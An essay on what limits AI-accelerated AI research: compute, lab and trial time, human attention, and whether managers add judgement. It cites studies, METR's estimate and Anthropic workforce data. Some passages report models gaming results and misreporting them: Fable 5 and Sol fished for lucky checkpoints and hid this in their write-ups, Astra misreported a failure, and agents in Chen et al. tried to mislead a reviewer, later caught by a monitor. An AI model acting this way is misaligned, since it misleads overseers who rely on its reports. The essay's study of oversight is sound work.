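If everyone worked four times as fast with the same chips, research would go about 2.15 times faster. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times faster. Other exponents it considers plausible would give from about 1.3 to 2.1. Redwood doubted that the real speedup of labour was anywhere near four and guessed 1.55, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times faster. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate of 1.15 to 1.2, starting from a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering.

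Under the same formula, oversight may slow research less than it seems. If human review cut the speedup of labour from four times to two, overall progress would fall from 1.75 times the usual pace to about 1.3. That is a quarter slower, because labour is only one of the inputs. The slowdown would be greater if labour could easily replace compute.

### Cells, patients and other slow things

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an agent from Google DeepMind, it produced five possible explanations in two days and ranked the team's own unpublished one first. Google DeepMind writes that the insight would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his team had already done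 the experiments. Anyone else would have had to wait for laboratory tests to find out which of the five plausible explanations was right.

Many scientists seem to be in that position. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British researchers for *AI in Science*, a 2026 study. Gamble (2026) interviewed Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Of the respondents, 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. About a quarter said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection, as did closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. The study relies on self-reports and didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, but Codreanu suspects that many are worth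 testing.

Checking AI output also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Respondents saved about seven hours a week, and nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on verification. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. In mathematics or computer science, checking means reading a proof or code, but in the life sciences it can mean running a new laboratory experiment. So choosing experiments well matters more when laboratory time is scarce, just as it does when computing is expensive.

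Robots can run more of these experiments at once, but they can't make each one much faster. In research on the nerve disease ALS, for example, turning patients' cells into motor neurons takes about three months, according to R&D World. An automated laboratory could grow a thousand dishes instead of ten, but they would still take three months. Two days of human review at the end would add only about 2% to the wait, but people would have a hundred times as many results to interpret. Google DeepMind says automated laboratories are also expensive, suit only some fields and are still at an early stage.

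Trials in patients are slower still. Google Cloud's *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026) estimates that bringing a drug to market takes about ten years and more than 2 billion dollars. These figures come from a sales presentation, but more careful ones would not change the comparison. If trials took six of those ten years, cutting the time for all other work to zero would make the process only 1.7 times as fast. An extra month of expert review would lengthen the ten-year process by less than 1%, and would be worthwhile if it even slightly reduced the chance of a failed trial or harm to patients.

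### Which limit comes first

These fields differ less in how much AI can do than in how long it takes to get a trustworthy answer.

| Kind of research | Time for one test | What probably limits it first |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a small model against a reliable score | Minutes | People, if they approve each run; otherwise chips |
| Small experiments whose results need interpretation, including much safety research | Hours | People who can design tests and judge results |
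| Experiments near the size of the largest models | Days to months | Computing power |
| Science done by simulation | Varies widely | Computing power and good data |
| Robotics | As long as the physical task takes | Data from the real world |
| Cell biology | Weeks to months | Laboratory capacity and the growth of cells |
| Drug development | Years | Trials in patients |

A single idea can pass through several of these rows. Karpathy expects AI companies to let agents tune small models and then "promote" the most promising ideas to larger ones, with people contributing at the edges if they wish. Each promotion is a good time for a person to check the work, because the next test takes more compute and there are far fewer results to review. In Karpathy's own run, spending half an hour on each of the 20 successful changes would have taken 10 hours, compared with 350 hours for all 700 changes.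 But a reviewer who sees only the successes can't notice a fault in the test that made good ideas fail, so it would also help to read a few of the other 680.

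## What does a human manager add when models judge research well?

Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, is the skill of choosing problems and experiments and knowing which results to trust. Deciding which of 20 promising changes to test at full scale, for example, takes this skill. If a model had better judgement than the person in charge, that person's corrections would on average make the research worse, though there might still be good reason to keep a person in charge.

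A manager can improve research by steering it away from dead ends and catching mistakes, and can also keep it safe and aimed at what people want. In the filter project, a manager would improve the research by predicting that the stricter filter won't work on a larger model. The manager would keep it aimed at what people want by noticing that the filter removes most of the pages in Zulu and asking whether the company is willing to serve Zulu speakers less well.

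As models become better than human managers at judging research, improving the research becomes a weaker reason to have a manager. The need for someone to keep the work safe may grow, because agents make more of the decisions and more depends on each one. But improving research and keeping it safe require much of the same understanding. A manager who can't follow why an agent chose an experiment will also struggle to notice that it serves the wrong goal, so managers may get worse at keeping the work safe as that job becomes more important.

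### When a second opinion helps

Suppose a manager and a model each judge which of two experiments is better. The manager is right 80% of the time, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the manager's. When they disagree, the manager decides whose choice to follow. The table shows how often the manager must settle these disagreements correctly for the pair to do better than the stronger of the two alone.

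| The model's judgement (illustrative) | Model is right | They disagree | Disagreements the manager must settle correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the manager's | 60% | 44% | more than 73% |
| About as good, with different mistakes | 80% | 32% | more than 50% |
| Stronger than the manager's | 95% | 23% | more than 83% |

A manager working with a weaker model would be right in 73% of their disagreements by always ignoring the model's view. The model may save a lot of labour, but the research depends on the manager's judgement.

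When the two are equally good, the manager only has to do better than chance at telling which is right to improve on either alone. A manager who could always tell would raise the pair's accuracy from 80% to 96%, so a human partner can add the most in this case.

With a stronger model, the manager's own choice is right in only 17% of disagreements. A manager who always overrules the model lowers the pair's accuracy from 95% back to 80%, and one who always defers only adds delay. To help, the manager has to recognise the few cases where the model is wrong.

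These figures depend on the manager's mistakes being unrelated to the model's. If both learned from the same papers, they will share more errors, and a second opinion will fix fewer of them.

### What happened in chess

Chess players have already gone through this sequence. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer, a month after beating him 4–0 without one. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in directing the computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

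We can learn from chess what a person adds to a stronger player's choices, but not what a person adds by deciding what research is for, because everyone in chess already agrees on what counts as winning.

Experiments on other tasks found a similar pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Combinations also did worse at making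 decisions than at creating content such as text. Most of these tasks were far shorter and simpler than managing research, and the experiments predate current AI agents.

Newer studies use tasks closer to research. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each with one of two randomly assigned models. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This measures how much a better model helps a person, so it doesn't show what the person contributes.

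Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the human contribution more directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would make small models less prone to faults such as deception or flattery. In 30 runs, the agents started from an experienced safety researcher's idea, which they could drop after a fair try. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

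That differs from Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong experiment, where agents running Opus 4.6 made much less progress when people didn't give them varied starting points. The newer model may need less direction, but the tasks also differ. In addition, the agents in both groups of the later study began with a survey of published research, so they already had plenty of human ideas.

The agents' best method also beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people proposed ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. People still chose what to measure, and that choice mattered a great deal. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests.

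### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic has tested whether models can make the small decisions that fill a research day. It selected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026, all of them points where the researcher then went in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview (April 2026).

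These figures come only from moments where the researcher had chosen badly, so they don't show that models choose better than researchers do. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Suppose researchers go astray in 20 of every 100 decisions. Mythos Preview's suggestions would then be better in about 13 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, or 29 in all. They would be better more than half the time only if researchers went astray in over two thirds of their decisions. A researcher who always followed the suggestions would probably do worse, but one who could tell when they were going astray and followed them only then would gain a lot. The judge also had to estimate how the model's suggestions would have turned out, because nobody had tried them.

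*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), by contrast, had people and models run their experiments and scored them. It set eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or adapting a model to a new purpose. The person or model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate agent, the same for everyone, wrote the code so that coding skill would not affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

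Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, and had at least two attempt each task without AI help in designing experiments. They then measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human score on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, so it could reach a score in about 17 hours that took the expert 40. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, while the experts' cost $9,123.

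The size of the lead is uncertain because there were only eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and the interval for the next model, Fable 5.1, includes the possibility that the experts are better. The trend is clearer. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months. So models have recently become much faster at reaching a good result, but the quality of their results hasn't sped up to a similar degree.

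The one advantage experts kept was a better basis for telling an improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any one-off gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

### Questions that don't come with a score

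Models do much worse when they have to invent something or work out what would answer a question. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a new way of training a model after its initial training. It compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model knew, in which an AI learns from its own past mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain by borrowing from older methods and Fable 5 found no useful improvement.

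Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. A manager who relied on the write-ups would have accepted two failures as discoveries.

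Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training, but they still fell short of its result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea remains difficult, as well as coming up with one. Their test sets a high standard, though, because it compares a single project by each model with one successful human paper, and many human projects never produce a method worth publishing.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. They did all the engineering, and the reviewers thought their first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the human teams' early ideas. But the reviewers gave the agents' finished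 papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' problems began when their first experiments failed. They dropped good hypotheses after small, weak tests and moved on to less interesting ones. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of starting again. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

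Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found most of the same failures.

Epoch AI has also graded models on its own staff's work, against the standard it expects of employees. The October round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two met 65% of the requirements on average. They also describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their work, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. Astra then mistakenly reported this as a key finding about what those models could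 do.

Newer models did better in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, but none of six models met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful with tests like Anthropic's, where one copy of Claude judges another's suggestions.

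### Why both sets of results can be true

The studies used different models, which explains part of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested Opus 4.8, which *TasteVal* also puts slightly below the experts, at 0.84 times their efficiency. The models in Epoch AI's invention test were older than Opus 5.5 too. But Hong's results from November include some of the newest models, so model age can't explain the whole difference.

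A larger difference is whether the goal comes with a score. Every task in *TasteVal* has one, and the researcher can check progress against it within minutes. If a model misreads an experiment, a lower score than expected soon reveals the mistake. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and nothing automatically corrected them when they accepted an inadequate one.

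Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the score on four tasks, which roughly halved the efficiency of two models. Opus 5.0 fell from slightly above the expert standard to about half of it. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts always had a score. Opus 5.0 handled the missing score better than an older model by building its own tests from public data that resembled the hidden test.

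Choosing an experiment is also a different skill from recognising a finding. A badly chosen experiment wastes one run, but a false finding affects the later work that builds on it. In both sets of studies, models were weak at telling real findings from lucky results. They kept lucky runs in Epoch AI's invention test, and Fable 5.1 rarely repeated its experiments in *TasteVal*. So people may add more by checking what the results mean than by choosing which experiments to run.

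The gap between people and models in inventing new methods may be smaller than it looks. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort the submissions by novelty and found no component new to the literature in any of the 540 by AI models or in any by experts. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned one, and 8% modified one. Prime Intellect, an AI company, similarly found no fundamentally new methods when it had agents compete to improve the training of a small model. Tests like these give neither people nor models much reason to invent, because tuning and combining known methods can win.

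*IdeaTaste* (2026) tried to measure how well models choose research ideas. It compared more than 90,000 proposals written by models with what human researchers in the same field went on to do. The models fell well short of the human level, more because their concrete approaches differed from people's than because they missed the directions people worked on. But this measures agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than the field would also score badly.

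A manager may have a stronger AI judge to work with when an agent tunes a model against a score than when the same agent writes up what the result means. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Fable 5.2 is often as good as an expert but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Its gaps no longer come from simple errors, so they are harder to describe and harder for a manager to learn. A manager who doesn't know where a model is weak can't tell when to overrule it.

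### Is judgement just another skill?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. These examples show that a skill can seem out of reach shortly before models learn it. But people tend to remember the skills that models went on to learn, so the examples are weak evidence of how many others models will learn.

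Recent measurements are better evidence. On *TasteVal*, GPT-4, from 2023, was about 3% as efficient as the experts, and Opus 5.5 passed them about three years later. Models are also getting better at predicting results, which lets a researcher skip experiments whose outcome is obvious. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and found that the best model had closed half the gap between a simple guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

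Some weaknesses in older models are already shrinking. Kirgis and colleagues cited a test in which models kept notes on a complex board game but didn't improve over 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models improved substantially over ten games.

Whether judgement about which problems to choose will improve as quickly depends largely on feedback. An experiment gives a score within hours, and a company can collect thousands of scores to train on. It may take years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. Good AI reviewers could provide faster feedback. In Kirgis and colleagues' main runs, the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft, and the human experts agreed. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as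 reliable.

Anthropic argues that AI research would still speed up a great deal even if models never learned to choose problems well, because most progress comes from many small improvements and new paradigms are years apart. People would then set the direction and agents would do the rest. The manager would make fewer decisions, but each would matter more, because faster agents can use more resources on a bad problem before anyone stops them.

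Models seem to be acquiring judgement about experiments, and some already judge them better than most managers when the goal is clear. There is much less evidence that models can choose problems well, because *TasteVal* doesn't test this and *IdeaTaste* measures only agreement with people. Models may catch up at choosing problems too, but a company that expects this would be relying on a trend measured in other tasks.

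### Deciding what people want

Predicting what people want is a skill, and a model could become better at it than any manager. But the common reply that no improvement in skill would let a model decide what people want is partly right. A correct prediction doesn't settle what to do, just as a perfect forecast of an election doesn't replace the vote. For example, a model might correctly predict that 70% of a company's customers would accept worse answers in Zulu in exchange for better ones in English. Someone would still have to decide whether the company should make the exchange.

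A manager's right to decide therefore comes from being answerable for the decision, not from having better judgement than the model. That right is limited because a manager at an AI company answers mainly to an employer, and the people the research affects may want something else, so keeping a person in charge doesn't settle who that person should be.

Better research judgement doesn't make an agent more honest about what it did, either. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 agent runs, and in eight of those the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer, for example by disguising a banned plan. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an AI monitor that read their reasoning found the cases. A manager who judges research less well than the agents would need a similar monitor to notice a more careful attempt.

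Many decisions about what people want also look like technical details. Jaffe and Sherburn published an example task, not included in their test, in which an agent chooses the best training text in nine languages. The available text includes 1.47 billion tokens, or fragments of words, in Mandarin and 12 million in Zulu. The score measures how badly the finished model predicts text in each language, and all nine languages count equally. If languages were weighted by number of speakers instead, a different choice of text might score best. An agent can find the best text for either score, but it can't determine by experiment which score is right.

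Suppose an agent finds a filter that lowers the error by 0.02 in eight of the nine languages and raises it by 0.10 in Zulu. The average error falls by about 0.007, so the agent reports an improvement. A manager who reads only the average will approve the filter without learning that there was a decision to make about Zulu. If the manager asks for the nine separate results, the decision takes a minute and no special research skill. But somebody has to know that the average could hide a worse result in one language, and in less familiar work the manager may not know what to ask for.

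## Where is human attention already the constraint?

A manager answering dozens of agents may not have time to ask for nine separate results instead of one average, even though asking takes only a minute. In a study of Anthropic's workforce, which the company published in October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become "the bottleneck for agent output". But output can grow faster than progress. The company's engineers now merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2024, while its models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before. People's inability to keep up with the checking may explain part of that difference, but there are other possible causes.

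### Six agent hours for every human hour

The study by Wilmers and colleagues draws on employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards for job candidates, and interviews with 17 employees. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers defined their measures.

By August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1. These figures cover only the sessions that employees run directly and any helper agents those sessions start, so agents that run entirely on their own would add to them. The ratios are approximate because Wilmers and colleagues assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week. If employees worked 50, the overall ratio would be 4.8 to 1. They also excluded only waits of more than 30 minutes, so some shorter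 waits may have counted as agent work.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. If people always answered at once, the average session would take a fifth as long.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take someone reading 250 words a minute to read everything the agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results for four groups of employees.

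| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer or researcher who spent the whole week reading would get through less than a tenth of the agent-written text. This estimate overstates how much people need to read, since much of what an agent writes on the way to a result stops mattering once the result is in. But it understates how long the important parts take, because it assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. That is a speed for ordinary prose, and checking an argument or a piece of code takes much longer.

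### The work of managing agents

Employees have responded by writing standing instructions, building dashboards, having one agent review another's work, and giving agents performance reviews, all to help them keep track. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". Its share of employees' sessions with Claude rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein puts it at 29% in the infrastructure group, the highest of any group.

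An automated classifier produced these percentages from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. The rise is too large to be chance in a sample of that size, but one line gives little evidence of whether someone was managing agents or doing the work themselves. The percentages are also shares of sessions, so they don't measure how much of the working day people spend managing agents.

Agents take up human attention partly because they are bad at showing which requests can wait. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. A person has to look at every request to find the serious one, which uses attention even when the answer takes seconds. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, connects this to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that began in the early 1980s. Its central idea is that automation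 changes people's work and creates new tasks, rather than simply reducing the work.

The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Some of this increase is normal when a company grows quickly, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

### Why a company short of attention hires fewer juniors

Junior people fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% of its technical staff to 14%. There was little change outside the technical departments. If human attention is scarce, one might expect the company to hire people at every level. But about a third of the managers in machine learning, and a fifth of those in software engineering, said that AI had led them to hire fewer people.

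These figures are shares of staff at Anthropic, which tripled in size in a year. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, they now employ about twice as many junior people as before. The staff might also have become more senior without AI, because a famous employer can choose among experienced applicants.

Still, the change fits what hiring managers said they wanted, which was more autonomy and judgement and less specialist knowledge. A junior engineer adds 40 hours of attention a week but also needs some of a senior colleague's. If agents are already waiting for the senior engineers, a new hire may lengthen the queue before shortening it. So Anthropic probably lacks people who can judge an agent's work unaided, which is a shortage of understanding as much as of hours. Hochstein points out that senior engineers all start as junior ones. If a company stops training juniors, it saves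 its reviewers' time now but will have fewer reviewers later.

### Does it matter that agents wait?

The 80% figure is less alarming if it includes nights. An agent that works for three hours, finishes at 6 p.m. and gets its next instruction at 9 a.m. has waited for 15 of 18 hours, or 83% of the time, even though nobody kept it waiting during the working day. The count of agent hours leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, but if the 80% figure includes them, nights and weekends could make up much of the waiting. Overnight waits delay research, but they don't show that anybody is overloaded.

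Hochstein makes a more basic objection: Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for a reply uses hardly any computing power, because the same chips can run other agents in the meantime. The wait matters only if something else depends on the answer, and an employee who can start ten agents for almost nothing will sensibly start some whose answers aren't urgent. Showing that attention limits the business would require finding important work that was ready to proceed but had to wait because the right person was busy.

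Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from. It makes the agents it studied, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. People under that pressure will run more agents than they can attend to, whether or not the extra agents are useful. However, Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be a leading indicator, because it has reorganised its work around AI further than most employers. The company has published totals and charts but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

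Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews about how AI is changing work at 58 companies. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles around it. Their accounts suggest that the changes in hiring aren't limited to Anthropic. But all 58 companies use Claude, and interviews can't establish how long work waits for people.

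### Code review

A shortage of attention is easiest to picture in coding, because a company normally wants somebody to read each change before adding it to the shared codebase. If a programmer spent four hours a week reading colleagues' changes in 2024, reading eight times as much code with the same care would take 32 hours a week.

Anthropic predicted in its June 2026 account, *When AI builds itself*, that its people would stop writing code and only review it. If they couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, review would "become the bottleneck to AI development". The Next Web reported that this was already true for the company's programmers. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change too, which reduces the review backlog to the extent that people can rely on Claude's reviews.

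Better agents also reduce the load on people, though not always by enough. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of coding sessions succeeded without correction in May 2026, as judged by Claude, up from 26% six months earlier. Suppose the number of these sessions grew fivefold over the same period. For every 100 sessions at the start, of which 74 failed, there would now be 500, of which 120 would fail. People would have 62% more failures to deal with, even though the agents had become far more reliable.

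People may have kept up by reading less carefully. Commits (saved sets of changes to the code) per engineer had risen about fivefold since December 2025. To look for signs of less careful reading in the quality of the code, Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no difference in how much of each was deleted or reversed within 90 days.

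They also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't yet, and found that output rose after adoption. Adoption wasn't random, as they acknowledge, so the early adopters may have been the engineers whose work suited agents best. The quality comparison is reassuring about ordinary bugs, which people usually notice, but less so about errors that go unnoticed, because people don't delete errors they haven't noticed.

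### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the main result. That 26% is at level 4, where a person still supervises and approves the work, and Anthropic put none of its research at level 5, where people have little or no involvement.

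According to the company, every part of its AI research still has a point where work could wait for a person. The index doesn't show how long the wait is.

Claude also made most of the ratings, and a model might overrate what models contribute. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model might also miss what people contribute. Wilmers and colleagues describe work done in private messages and unrecorded meetings as "invisible" in a company that relies heavily on AI. If a team decides over lunch to drop a line of research and Claude then runs the project that replaces it, a rater with only the written record could easily credit Claude with leading the work.

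### More code, but not as many releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise.

Twice as many changes may not mean twice as much work, because people can reach a company's numerical target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. And with the same share of changes reversed, the number reversed doubled, from 20 in 1,000 to 40 in 2,000 if the rate was 2%. The developers also had twice as many changes to review, so each change got less attention unless they spent twice as long on reviewing or had AI do some of it. Reversals can't show whether attention fell, because somebody has to find a fault before reversing a change.

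Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise to match.

At the top of that range, 2.8 times the activity came with 1.3 times the releases. A shortage of chips for training models can't explain much of this, since most software doesn't need them. A shortage of reviewers could, because people have to check code before it is released. But so could slow testing, disagreements about what the product should do, or releases that each contain more changes than before. A shortage of reviewers is less likely to explain the downloads, because reviewers don't affect whether people want the finished program. Some of the extra code may have gone into software that few people wanted.

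### Progress at about twice the earlier rate

In AI research, the closest equivalent to a count of finished products is how fast the models improve. METR studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews and access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

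METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

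When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the lower figure is misleading. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and they mostly cover tasks with clear answers, which agents handle best.

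METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them.

Some well-informed people had expected a smaller speedup. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

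*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The assessment's redactions matter most for this finding. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz regrets, and without it nobody outside can tell how METR ruled them out. Anthropic also removed estimates of algorithmic progress, and said it aimed to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

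METR's conclusion and Wilmers and colleagues' finding that human attention is a bottleneck can both be right. People may limit the pace today while the company keeps finding ways to need less of their attention, so that the limit rises every few months and the acceleration continues. If those ways include reading less of the work, the same record of progress would be equally consistent with a growing oversight gap.

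### Where the rest of the output goes

Part of the gap between eight times the code and twice the progress exists only because lines of code overstate what people achieve. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the figure implies for researchers and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument assumes that each line of code is as good as before and no wordier. METR published it, but others there disagree with the conclusion.

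Surveys of researchers don't settle how much they gain from AI. The median estimate in Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff was a fourfold gain, but Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in another survey, which Anthropic used in a February risk report, because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

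Under Redwood Research's formula for combining labour and computing power, research labour would have to be roughly 4.2 times as productive for AI to raise progress to 1.8 times the old rate while chips grew as usual. The staff reported a similar productivity gain in March. Review, code of little value, and the parts of research that aren't coding account for the gap between eight times the code and 4.2 times the labour productivity. Under the formula, the gap between 4.2 times the labour productivity and 1.8 times the progress is due to limited computing power.

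If eight times the code meant eight times the labour, with nothing lost at the earlier stage, progress would run at about 2.4 times the old rate. So even if human review caused all of that loss, removing the review would speed up progress by only about a third. This bound is loose because the figures for code and for progress cover different periods, the formula is itself a guess, and agents that never had to wait for people might write far more than eight times the code. Still, it suggests that human review explains less of the gap than computing power does.

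Low-value output could take up much of the remaining human attention. Anthropic reports that its employees use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and clean-up that people had put off for years. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic can't have thought them urgent if it had gone without them for so long.

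Diminishing returns can create a large gap between the number of tasks completed and the value produced, even with unlimited chips and a reviewer who is always available. Suppose a researcher always does the most valuable task first, and each further task is worth 70% of the one before. Completing eight tasks instead of one then produces only about 3.1 times the value.

### Data that would separate the causes

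Times are the simplest data to collect. For each experiment, a company could record when it was ready to run, when it got its chips, when it finished, when somebody opened the result, and when that person decided what to do. The company would also need to know what the reviewer was doing in the meantime, because a delay while the reviewer sleeps needs a different fix from a delay while the reviewer answers 30 other agents.

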